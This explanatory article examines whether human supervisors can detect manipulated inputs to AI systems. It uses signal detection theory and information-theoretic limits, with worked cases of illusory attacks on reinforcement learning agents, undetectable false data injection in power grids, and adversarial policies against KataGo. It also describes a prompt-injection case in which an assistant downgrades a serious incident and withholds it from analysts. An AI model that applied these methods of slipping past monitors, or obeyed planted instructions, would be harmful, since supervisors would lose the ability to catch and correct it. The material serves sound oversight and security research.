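# Whether human supervisors can detect adversarially manipulated inputs to AI decision systems

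## What supervisors are asked to notice, and how noticing is measured

An AI decision system takes in information and either acts on it or recommends an action. Such systems sort job applications, score borrowers, assist in surgery and identify people at a distance. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview classes all of these uses as high-risk. Because these systems err, organisations often appoint a supervisor, a person who watches a system and has the power to question, correct or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that draws on computer science, psychology and law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its behaviour or setting creates a risk. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

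Most errors are accidents, but some happen because an attacker arranges for the system to receive an input that will make it decide wrongly. Such an input is a manipulated input, and the system under attack is the victim. A supervisor who is good at catching ordinary mistakes may still be bad at detecting manipulated inputs, because an attacker can test inputs beforehand and keep the ones that people overlook.

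One example is a delivery drone that flies itself from a warehouse to a hospital. Its software chooses the course using satellite positioning, a compass and a downward-facing camera. An operator in a control room sees a moving dot on a map, a video feed, and readings for height, speed and battery, and can order the drone home or fly it by hand. An attacker wants to steal the parcel by making the drone land in the wrong field.

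### Four kinds of manipulated input

An attacker could alter data by changing a file or message before the software reads it, such as the coordinates in a flight plan or the pixel values of a camera image. Researchers call a single altered input, such as an image or a text, an adversarial example if the model misjudges it. The supervisor can often open the same item that the model received, but may not be able to see the change. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a threat analysis from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, describes adversarial attacks as embedding imperceptible patterns in inputs.

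In other systems the supervisor never opens the altered item. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant in a security operations centre, which monitors an organisation's networks for break-ins. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up background material and rates the severity of each incident. An attacker plants instructions in the background material, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident and fails to pass it on to a human analyst, who therefore sees nothing.

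A second route is to place a physical object in view of the camera. The thief paints a copy of the hospital's landing mark on the field. No file has changed, and the camera correctly shows a mark that is really there. The operator can see it in the video feed if the picture is sharp and they happen to be looking. Seeing it may not help much, because most people would take a tarpaulin with a strange pattern for an ordinary tarpaulin.

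Attackers can also use spoofing, which means sending a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) explains how this works with GPS. A transmitter imitates the satellites' signals. The real signals are weak when they arrive, so a stronger fake easily overpowers them, and the receiver calculates a wrong position or time. A drone's operator can't see the radio signals, only a dot on a map computed from them, and a careful attacker can keep the dot moving along the planned route while the drone drifts off it.

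An independent channel, meaning a source of information about the world that the attacker does not control and the AI system does not filter, could expose the drift. The flight simulator in the GPS study provided one, because its scripts falsified the navigation data but left the view outside the cockpit accurate. The drone operator can use the video feed in the same way if the ground below has recognisable features and the attacker has not tampered with the feed as well.

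The last kind is behaviour by another party, with nothing forged. A second drone repeatedly approaches from the left at a lawful distance. Each time, the collision-avoidance software turns the delivery drone to the right, until its battery runs low and it lands where the thief is waiting. An adversarial policy is a way of acting that makes a particular AI agent fail through moves any participant could make. Usually a second AI has learned it. The policy steers the victim into a blind spot, a class of situations that an otherwise strong system reliably misjudges. The best-studied examples come from the board game Go, where such play beats programs stronger than any human. In the drone case, the operator can see the other drone and every reading on the screen is correct, so checking the screen against the world reveals no discrepancy. The operator can notice only that the delivery drone is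 responding badly.

An attacker can also target the supervisor's own tools. Ditz and colleagues' diagram of oversight shows staff receiving operating data from the AI system and decision support from a separate IT system, both of which are points of attack. It also shows users sending complaints and reports directly to the oversight staff. If the hospital calls to ask where its parcel is, the operator has an independent source of information that a radio transmitter can't interfere with.

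### Odd input, wrong decision, attack

"The operator noticed" can mean that the operator saw that an input looked odd, realised that the AI's decision was wrong, or recognised an attack. Studies often mix these three meanings.

Odd inputs are common, and most are not adversarial. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial causes of unexpected output from non-adversarial ones such as distribution shift, where conditions move away from those in the training data. For a drone's camera, fog and a new car park are both examples of such a shift. An odd input also need not cause a wrong decision. An operator may spot a strange tarpaulin and watch the drone fly correctly past it.

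The operator may also see the drone descending over a field, take the controls, and blame a faulty compass. Taking control is enough to save the parcel, but the diagnosis affects what the operator does next. An operator who blames a broken GPS receiver will switch to the backup, which picks up the same false signal.

Recognising an attack takes more evidence than noticing an error. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against treating every model error as a successful attack, and set four conditions for identifying one: a feasible path for the attacker, a defined threat model (an account of who the attacker is and what they can do), an observable behaviour of the AI system, and a violated operational objective such as safe navigation. They add that the evidence may have to be statistical, because AI behaviour can vary from run to run. A drone operator in mid-flight can observe the behaviour and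 perhaps the violated objective, but evidence for the other conditions usually comes later, if at all, and to someone else. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, where people such as system designers review behaviour over many cases. Only the systemic reviewers are in a position to see a pattern such as repeated drone losses near one village.

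Descriptions of the supervisor's job disagree on whether it includes recognising attacks. Gaube and colleagues list "spotting malicious manipulation" separately from detecting inaccurate outputs and recognising failures. Ditz and colleagues list malfunctions, unsafe states, inaccurate outputs and outputs that threaten fundamental rights, but not manipulation by an outsider, even though their paper is about attackers. Experiments differ in a similar way. Some ask participants which of two images someone has tampered with, which prompts them to look for oddities and gives them a warning that nobody gets on an ordinary shift. Others ask whether the AI's answer is right. These are different tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence about performance on the other.

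### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Researchers who want a number for any of these achievements mostly turn to signal detection theory, which treats the observer as a detector giving yes-or-no answers to a stream of cases, some containing the signal and some not. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought it to the supervision of AI, for inaccurate and unfair outputs. For manipulated inputs the two basic quantities are these:

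- The hit rate, *H*, is the share of manipulated inputs that the supervisor flags.
- The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of untouched inputs that the supervisor wrongly flags.

A hit rate means little by itself, since a supervisor who flags everything scores 100%. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), combines the two rates into a measure of how well the observer tells manipulated from untouched inputs, whatever their readiness to raise an alarm. A companion figure, the criterion *c*, captures that readiness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

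$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A hit rate of 75% becomes 0.67 and a false-alarm rate of 15% becomes −1.04, so *d′* is 1.71. Someone who guesses flags manipulated and clean inputs equally often and gets a *d′* of zero. The criterion in this example is 0.18, which indicates a slight reluctance to flag inputs.

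*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models act as the overseer, describes *d′* as the gap the overseer perceives between good work and bad, and *c* as the point along that gap at which the overseer starts to reject work. Accuracy can change because the overseer sees the difference better or has become more suspicious, and these call for different remedies. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations of AI advice that report only accuracy and agreement with the machine, because these figures do not show whether the system's design has moved the user's threshold.

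One problem in comparing published figures is that many come from few trials. If a pilot meets one false signal in a simulator session and catches it, the raw hit rate is 100% and Φ⁻¹ is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of manipulated inputs, which makes the pilot's score 1.5 out of 2, or 75%. That figure is plausible but tells us almost nothing, because it comes from a single trial. A usable *d′* needs many trials, and realistic simulations of attacks seldom have many.

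The term "false alarm" can also mislead, because its meaning depends on the task. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) considers cases where the person and the AI disagree, and counts accepting correct AI advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. A supervisor who accepts all the incorrect advice therefore has a false-alarm rate of 100%. On a test of flagging manipulated inputs, the same supervisor would have a false-alarm rate of zero if they never flagged anything.

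### Why most alarms are false

The chance that a flagged input was manipulated depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are manipulated. Suppose the supervisor has the 75% hit rate and 15% false-alarm rate from the example above, and 1 input in 1,000 is manipulated. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are manipulated, and the supervisor flags 75 of them. The supervisor also flags 14,985 of the 99,900 untouched inputs. Of the 15,060 alarms, 75 are real, or about 1 in 200.

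The same supervisor looks very different at other base rates.

| Base rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |

The top row corresponds to an experiment in which half the images are fakes. In most workplaces, fakes are presumably as rare as in the bottom row, or rarer, so someone who does well in the laboratory could raise mostly false alarms at work, and colleagues would soon learn to ignore them.

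Raising the threshold has limited benefit. If *d′* stays at 1.71 and the false-alarm rate is cut from 15% to 0.1%, the hit rate drops to about 8%, and still only 1 alarm in 13 is real. To keep the 75% hit rate and make half of the alarms real, the supervisor would need a *d′* of about 3.9.

How suspicious should a supervisor be, then? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for the best threshold, which in the terms used here is

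$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{untouched})}{\Pr(\text{manipulated})} \times \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

The supervisor should raise the alarm only when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely with manipulation as without it. The *V* terms are the values of correctly passing an untouched input and of a hit, and the *C* terms are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. With 1 manipulated input in 1,000 and equal stakes in manipulated and untouched cases, β\* is 999, and a supervisor with a *d′* of 1.71 following this rule would catch fewer than one attack in a thousand. The threshold in the worked example makes sense only if the stakes in a manipulated case are about 730 times those in an untouched one, which may well be true for a drone over a city. Still, a very low hit rate doesn't prove laziness, because a supervisor who passes nearly every input may be correctly applying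 the costs their employer has set. The attacker also chooses when to attack, so an average over a quiet year is a poor guide to how the supervisor will perform on the day of an attack.

Plain accuracy is close to useless as a measure under these conditions, because a supervisor who never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time, while the supervisor in the example is right about 85% of the time.

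Long stretches without an attack also favour automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Accepting the output despite contrary evidence should appear as a stricter criterion for reporting an attack, while no longer looking should lower *d′*, because supervisors cannot use evidence they have not seen to tell manipulated inputs from clean ones. Experimenters have tested both the bias and possible remedies.

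### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides the problem between people and engineering. For people, the European Commission's *Article 14* page says providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that supervisors can monitor, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, override the output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Anomalies and unexpected performance correspond fairly well to odd inputs and wrong decisions, but the article does not mention recognising an attack.

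The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a duty to make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. This includes technical measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as "adversarial examples or model evasion". An opponent's lawful moves arguably fit that wording, though the article's examples concern data and models. Article 15 also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 14 sets no hit rate for the supervisor and does not require anyone to measure one. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, has warned that simply adding a human to a decision process does not inherently improve the outcome.

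As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed both without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one had been published by then, on quality management.

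These rules would apply to the delivery drone indirectly, because civil aviation has its own EU legislation. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. What a drone operator must be able to notice will depend on those aviation rules.

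## Theory: how hard to detect a manipulation can be made

How often a supervisor detects manipulated inputs depends on skill, attention and how much evidence the attacker leaves. If manipulated inputs look exactly like ordinary ones, and each kind of input appears exactly as often as it normally would, training will not help. Information theory sets an upper limit on detection that applies to both people and software. Researchers have designed attacks on simulated AI agents and on electricity grids that show how far an attacker can lower that limit, and what the attacker must know and control to do it.

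### A test between two hypotheses

Suppose a supervisor watches one drone flight and must decide whether somebody has interfered. Let *P* be the probability distribution of what the supervisor might see if nobody has interfered, and *Q* the distribution if somebody has. If a blurred camera image has a probability of 1% under *P* and 3% under *Q*, seeing one is mild evidence of an attack.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no rule does better than comparing the ratio of the two probabilities with a threshold, such as β\*. When observations arrive one after another, the supervisor adds the logarithms of their ratios and compares the total with the logarithm of the threshold.

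Even this rule works badly if *P* and *Q* are close together. The usual measure of their distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_o P(o)\,\ln\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}$$

This is how strongly, on average, the evidence from an untouched flight favors the hypothesis that nobody interfered. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, start from a standard inequality that ties this divergence to the errors any detector must make. In terms of the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, it is

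$$F\ln\frac{F}{H}+(1-F)\ln\frac{1-F}{1-H}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between how often the detector flags and passes normal flights and how often it flags and passes attacked ones. Sorting observations into "flag" and "pass" can reduce the divergence between two distributions but cannot increase it. The inequality therefore holds for any detector whose answer depends only on the observations, whether it is a neural network or an experienced operator. It still holds if the detector relies on guesses or hunches, because these add no information about the flight beyond what is in the observations.

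If a supervisor tolerates a false-alarm rate of 15% and the divergence is 0.1, the hit rate can't exceed about 35%. At a divergence of 0.01 the limit is just over 20%, and at zero it is 15%, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the supervisor can do no better than guessing. For a supervisor to reach a hit rate of 75% at that false-alarm rate, the attack must have a divergence of at least 0.8.

Small divergences add up across flights. If an attacker interferes with 100 separate flights at a divergence of 0.01 each, the total for someone reviewing them all together is 1, and the ceiling rises to about 80%. That reviewer may therefore detect interference that an operator watching a single flight has almost no chance of detecting. If the divergence is exactly zero, reviewing more flights does not help.

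These ceilings overstate what a supervisor can detect. Reaching them requires knowing both the normal and the attacked distributions, but a real supervisor knows the normal one only from experience and the attacked one hardly at all.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues turned the inequality into a recipe for attackers. Their victims are reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The attacker sits between the agent and the world and replaces what the agent observes. An illusory attack does as much damage as possible while keeping the divergence under a limit ε:

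$$\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\text{victim's total reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\nu})\le\varepsilon$$

Here ν is the attacker's way of choosing false observations, ρ is the normal distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions, and ρ_ν is that distribution under attack. When ε is zero, the attack is called a perfect illusory attack. During training, a penalty on divergence grows when the attacker exceeds the limit and shrinks when the attacker is safely below it.

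Earlier attacks instead limited how far each observation could move from the truth. That limit makes sense for a single photograph, but it can fail badly over a sequence, because many small changes may add up to a film in which objects move in physically impossible ways. An illusory attack can falsify observations by a large amount, provided that the false sequence could have happened and occurs about as often as it should.

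The paper's smallest example has one decision and two possible starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the hospital's landing pad is occupied on a third of flights and clear on the rest. The drone receives a report about the pad and then either waits or lands.

An attacker who always lies does the most damage, because the drone makes the wrong choice every time. But "occupied" then comes up on two thirds of flights, which anyone who keeps a tally can notice. A supervisor who raises the alarm when at least 15 out of 30 reports are "occupied" would catch this attacker 98% of the time and raise a false alarm in 4% of clean runs.

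A more careful attacker always lies when the pad is occupied, but lies only half the time, at random, when it is clear. The reports then have these frequencies:

$$\Pr(\text{“occupied”})=\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13,\qquad \Pr(\text{“clear”})=\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23$$

These are the normal frequencies, so the divergence is zero and the tally doesn't reveal the manipulation. Yet the drone lands every time the pad is occupied. It chooses correctly on only one flight in three, when the pad is clear and the attacker happens to tell the truth.

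A stealthy attack has to let the drone choose correctly some of the time. If a correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the attack lowers the drone's average reward from 1 to 1/3, whereas constant lying would lower it to 0. For their own version, Franzmeyer and colleagues give 1 without an attack, 0 under constant lying and 1/6 under the stealthy attack, which would follow if a correct choice were worth 2 in the rarer state and 1/2 in the more common one.

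In both versions the victim acts sensibly on what it observes. An operator who checks the drone's decision to land against the same report will agree with it. With an adversarial example, by contrast, a person who looks at the altered picture can often see that the model has misjudged it.

### Stealth in longer tasks

The same idea works when the agent acts many times in a row. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The starting position is random, and a lean to the left is as likely as an equal lean to the right. A perfect illusory attacker shows the agent the mirror image of the true starting position. From then on, the attacker runs a simulation of the cart, feeds in the agent's actions, and shows the agent the result. The agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls over.

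An earlier version of the paper contains detailed results for four simulated tasks. The automated detector was a neural network trained to predict the next observation, with its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The table gives the victim's score, with the share of runs the detector flagged in parentheses. SA-MDP is one of the older attacks, which limit the size of each change.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
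|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.1%) | 9 (99.7%) | 9 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (97.7%) | −1,170 (4.9%) | −1,205 (3.6%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (97.1%) | −179 (4.7%) | 6 (3.3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3.4%) | −762 (95.6%) | −158 (3.5%) | 679 (3.2%) |

In CartPole, making the attack undetectable barely reduced the damage it did. In Hopper, where the agent controls a simulated body that has to travel forwards, the perfectly undetectable attack left the victim with about 70% of its normal score. Such an attack can do limited damage because the attacker can use only false observations that fit the task.

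The learned attacks in the table used a penalty for breaking the simulated physics, which is simpler than the full KL limit. For the final version, Franzmeyer and colleagues used the KL limit and a stronger detector, which again caught nearly all of the older attacks and very few of the illusory ones.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested whether a victim could be made to tolerate manipulated observations. They used randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the inputs so that small changes matter less. It improved victims' results under attack by an average of 61% when the attacker could make only small changes, but by 15% when the limit was four times as large. Defense against larger changes therefore depends more on detection.

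The attacker needs extensive knowledge and access. In these experiments it knew the true state at every step and how the environment responds to actions, and it could practise against the victim beforehand. It also had to control everything the victim observed. Such effort is conceivable, and Franzmeyer and colleagues cite the computer worm Stuxnet as a case where attackers put a high priority on avoiding detection.

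The divergence is also hard to calculate, because it involves every sequence of hidden states that could lie behind what the victim sees. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated it exactly only for the one-step example and used an estimate elsewhere. Jain (2024), in *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the formulation to two steps in a custom environment and produced a seriously damaging attack that was difficult to detect. Only perfect attacks come with a mathematical guarantee, so for longer tasks the claim that a learned attack is hard to detect is based on the detectors that researchers have tried.

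### The human study

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether ten graduate students who did not know the study's purpose could see the difference. Each student watched an introductory video of CartPole and of Pendulum, in which the agent has to hold a swinging rod upright, and then judged a series of short clips at their own pace. The session took about 15 minutes.

The 18 Pendulum clips lasted 100 frames each. Six showed no attack, six an SA-MDP attack and six a learned illusory attack. The 24 CartPole clips lasted only ten frames each and had the same three categories, plus six clips of MNP, another older attack, which doesn't work on Pendulum. For each clip, students marked whether the system was "the same as the one from the introduction video". The researchers chose this wording to avoid suggesting an attack.

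| Share of clips judged suspicious | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP attack | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| MNP attack | – | 83.3% | 83.3% |

In signal detection terms, the students' sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.3 for SA-MDP attacks and about zero for illusory attacks. A statistical test distinguished both of the older attacks from clean clips, but not the illusory attack.

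That last result is weak evidence, because the test could have missed the students doing slightly better or slightly worse than chance. The percentages are consistent with nine people each judging six clips per category and task, so one student's answers may be missing. Each overall figure except the one for MNP would then rest on 108 judgements. Even if all of those were independent, the gap between 34.2% and 32.4% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The students also wrongly flagged about a third of the clean clips, which suggests that they had not learned much from one introductory video about how the systems normally move.

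An expert would have done no better than the students against a perfect illusory attack, because they saw only what the attacker chose to show, and such an attack is mathematically undetectable from that alone. However, the clips came from learned attacks, which may contain faint traces that a trained person could find in longer footage. The study is more informative about the older attacks, where it shows that people with no training and no warning can spot movement that breaks the rules of a simple physical system, although less reliably than software. In CartPole, they flagged two thirds of SA-MDP clips and more than a third of clean ones, while the detector, which had whole runs to work with, flagged 99.7% and 3.1%.

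### False readings in a power grid

In a related case from electricity grids, the target is a standard statistical program rather than an AI system. Control centre staff can't measure everything they need to know about a grid, so software estimates the grid's state from meter readings. Staff use the estimate to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more.

Because meters fail, the software also checks the readings for errors. In the simplified linear model that engineers call the DC model, the readings *z* depend on the state *x* through

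$$z=\mathbf{H}x+e$$

where *e* is measurement error and the bold **H** is a matrix that describes the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines (it has nothing to do with the hit rate). The software finds the state that fits the readings best,

$$\hat{x}=(\mathbf{H}^{T}W\mathbf{H})^{-1}\mathbf{H}^{T}Wz$$

where *W* gives more weight to the more precise meters. It then compares the actual readings with the readings that the estimated state would produce. If the size of the difference, ‖*z* − **H***x̂*‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data.

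Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can change the estimate at will without affecting this check. The attacker picks any error *c* to introduce into the state and adds *a* = **H***c* to the readings. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_{\text{bad}}=(\mathbf{H}^{T}W\mathbf{H})^{-1}\mathbf{H}^{T}W(z+\mathbf{H}c)=\hat{x}+c$$

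and the new difference is

$$(z+\mathbf{H}c)-\mathbf{H}(\hat{x}+c)=z-\mathbf{H}\hat{x}$$

The two **H***c* terms cancel, so if the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too.

For example, two equally precise meters measuring the same quantity might read 10.1 and 9.9, so the estimate is 10 and each reading differs from it by 0.1. If an attacker adds 5 to the first meter, the readings are 15.1 and 9.9, the estimate is 12.5, and each reading differs from it by 2.6, which looks like a fault. If the attacker adds 5 to both meters, the estimate is 15 and each reading again differs from it by only 0.1. The check misses this second attack because it only measures whether the meters agree with each other.

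In a real grid, the attacker must know **H**, which changes whenever equipment goes out of service, and must control the right meters, though possibly only a few. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually introduce a chosen error into one state variable by controlling ten meters. Their results apply to the DC model, and they caution that the effect on large grids may be limited because the linear approximation is less accurate there.

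*Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that engineers commonly call this an "undetectable attack". It is undetectable by the standard check, but not necessarily by other means. The false readings match honest readings from a grid in state *x* + *c*, which is the state an unsuspecting operator will estimate, as *Sparse Attack Construction and State Estimation in the Smart Grid* (2015) points out. Someone who knows how the grid normally behaves at that time of day may find that state implausible. In terms of the KL limit, the attack can pass the standard check while the divergence is still large. To reduce the divergence, the attacker must also choose a *c* that leads to an ordinary-looking state. Liu and colleagues thought that experienced operators might notice anomalies, but left the question to further research.

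### Why randomness gives the attacker cover

An attacker can falsify observations without changing their distribution only if the observations vary. If the landing pad were always clear, a single report of "occupied" would reveal the attack, and the only undetectable policy would be to tell the truth. A false report is believable because the pad is unpredictable. Very little unpredictability is enough in CartPole. Its physics is fully predictable, but its starting state is random, so the attacker can choose a false start and then report any sequence of observations that follows from it under the physics.

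Measurement noise helps in a similar way. Suppose that a sensor's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an attacker shifts one reading by δ. Then

$$d'=\frac{\delta}{\sigma},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{\delta^{2}}{2\sigma^{2}}$$

With a position sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 metres, a 5-metre shift gives even an ideal observer a *d′* of only 1. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the same shift gives a *d′* of 5 and is very easy to detect. If the shift is steady, averaging 100 readings with independent errors makes *d′* ten times as large. Averaging helps less when errors persist from one reading to the next, as they often do in real sensors.

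Noise is also why the grid software needs a threshold above zero. Liu and colleagues describe a generalized attack that exploits this margin. The false readings need not fit together perfectly, as long as the leftover disagreement is small enough to pass for ordinary meter error. This lets the attacker introduce larger errors, or attack where a perfect fit is impossible.

In the board game Go, both players and any onlooker see the stones exactly as they are, so an opponent can't hide a manipulation in observation error or present the program with a false position. An adversarial policy instead exploits a blind spot in the program. The positions it creates don't have to resemble ordinary play, so their divergence from normal games may be enormous. In that case the upper limit on detection is high, and how close an onlooker comes to it depends on how well they understand the game.

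### What an independent channel changes

The KL limit applies to a detector that sees only what the attacker controls. Now give the supervisor an independent channel, and call its contents *Y*. The divergence between normal and attacked flights splits into two parts, one for the original observations *O* and one for how *Y* relates to them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{O,Y}\|Q_{O,Y})=\mathrm{KL}(P_O\|Q_O)+\mathbb{E}_{P_O}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{Y|O}\|Q_{Y|O})\big]$$

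A perfect illusory attacker makes the first part zero. The attacker cannot control the second part, because *Y* depends on what is really happening and the attacker has shown the drone something else.

Suppose the landing-pad operator can also see a camera feed that the attacker can't tamper with. The report contradicts the camera on two thirds of flights under the careful attack, and never when there is no attack. An operator who compares the two has only a 1 in 27 chance of missing the attack on three flights in a row. Even if the camera shows the pad's true state only 90% of the time, an operator who flags every contradiction has a hit rate of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on a single flight. That gives a *d′* of about 1.6, compared with zero for the report alone.

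The algebra of the power grid leads to the same conclusion. If the attacker cannot alter some of the meters, **H***c* must be zero at each of them. When those meters alone are enough to determine the grid's state, the only *c* that satisfies this condition is zero, so the attack is impossible. In the two-meter example, protecting one meter is enough to prevent the attack.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the victim gets no trustworthy reward signal during an attack. The hospital's call about a missing parcel would give the drone operator such a signal, though it would arrive late.

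Extra equipment doesn't always add an independent channel. Spoofing fools a drone's main and backup satellite receivers in the same way, so they still agree with each other. The new information must also concern what the attacker is falsifying, and somebody has to use it. An experiment in the earlier version of *Illusory Attacks* tested both conditions on AI victims in CartPole, where an undisturbed agent scores 500. When the attacker falsified only the cart's position and speed, leaving the pole's readings true, an ordinary agent still scored about 10, while an agent that had trained against an attacker scored 182. When the attacker falsified only the pole's readings, the ordinary agent scored 9 and the trained one 16. True information about the pole was far more useful than true information about the cart, but only to an agent that had learned to rely on it.

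## Game experiments: how adversarial policies beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest demonstrations of adversarial policies come from games. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) studied simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play, practising against copies of themselves. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers stopped the runner's training and trained a new blocker, rewarding it only for beating that runner. Instead of learning to block, the new blocker collapsed on the ground and moved its limbs in odd ways, and the runner, whose inputs included the blocker's position, fell over. The runner coped far better when the researchers hid the blocker's movements from it.

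Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that these robots performed below human level, so limited skill might explain their defeats. In a physics simulation, small changes to the victim's actions are also often enough to make it lose. Go is a harder test because the best programs are far stronger than any human and an attacker has to induce a real blunder. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

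### The rules that matter

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces normally cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The opponent can surround and capture a group without two such spaces, however large it is.

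A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in an area that borders only their own stones. Human players usually agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before scoring. Tromp–Taylor scoring skips that step, so a doomed stone that hasn't been captured still counts for its owner and prevents the opponent from scoring the empty area it borders.

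KataGo's neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible next move, called the policy, and an estimate of the chance of winning, called the value. KataGo then searches by following promising sequences of moves, evaluating the positions they lead to with the network, and using the results to update its estimate of the first move. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they mainly attacked, which they call Latest, was about as good as a top-100 European player when it used no search, and much stronger than the best humans when it used 4,096 visits.

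KataGo learned from self-play, which gave some reason to expect that it would be hard to exploit. In theory, idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play may fall short, because a program that plays only itself learns to handle the situations that its own play creates. It can also cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one and loses to another.

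### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not adapt as the adversary learned. In ordinary self-play, a program trains on both sides' moves. The adversary trained only on positions where it was its own turn, because training on KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

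The attack also changes how the program searches for moves. A normal Go program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. When the adversary's search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it instead samples a reply from the victim's policy network. An ordinary search rejects a plan that a competent reply would refute, but the adversary can pursue such a plan if this particular victim is unlikely to play that reply.

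This shortcut models the victim as playing without search. A more exact version runs the victim's full search at each of those points but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the shortcut and gave the adversary 600 visits per move.

The adversary started from a random network, partly because the attacker was not supposed to have KataGo's weights (the numbers that determine how a network behaves) and partly to encourage exploration. A random player loses to KataGo almost every game, so wins alone would have taught it very little. It could still learn from losses because, with KataGo's training method, the network also learns to predict other outcomes, such as which player will own each point at the end. The researchers also used a curriculum in which the adversary first faced an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a later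 version once its win rate passed a threshold. When it could beat the latest version, they let KataGo search more and more deeply.

The attacker in these experiments can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see its weights. Anyone can get at least this much access to KataGo by downloading it for free. During a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

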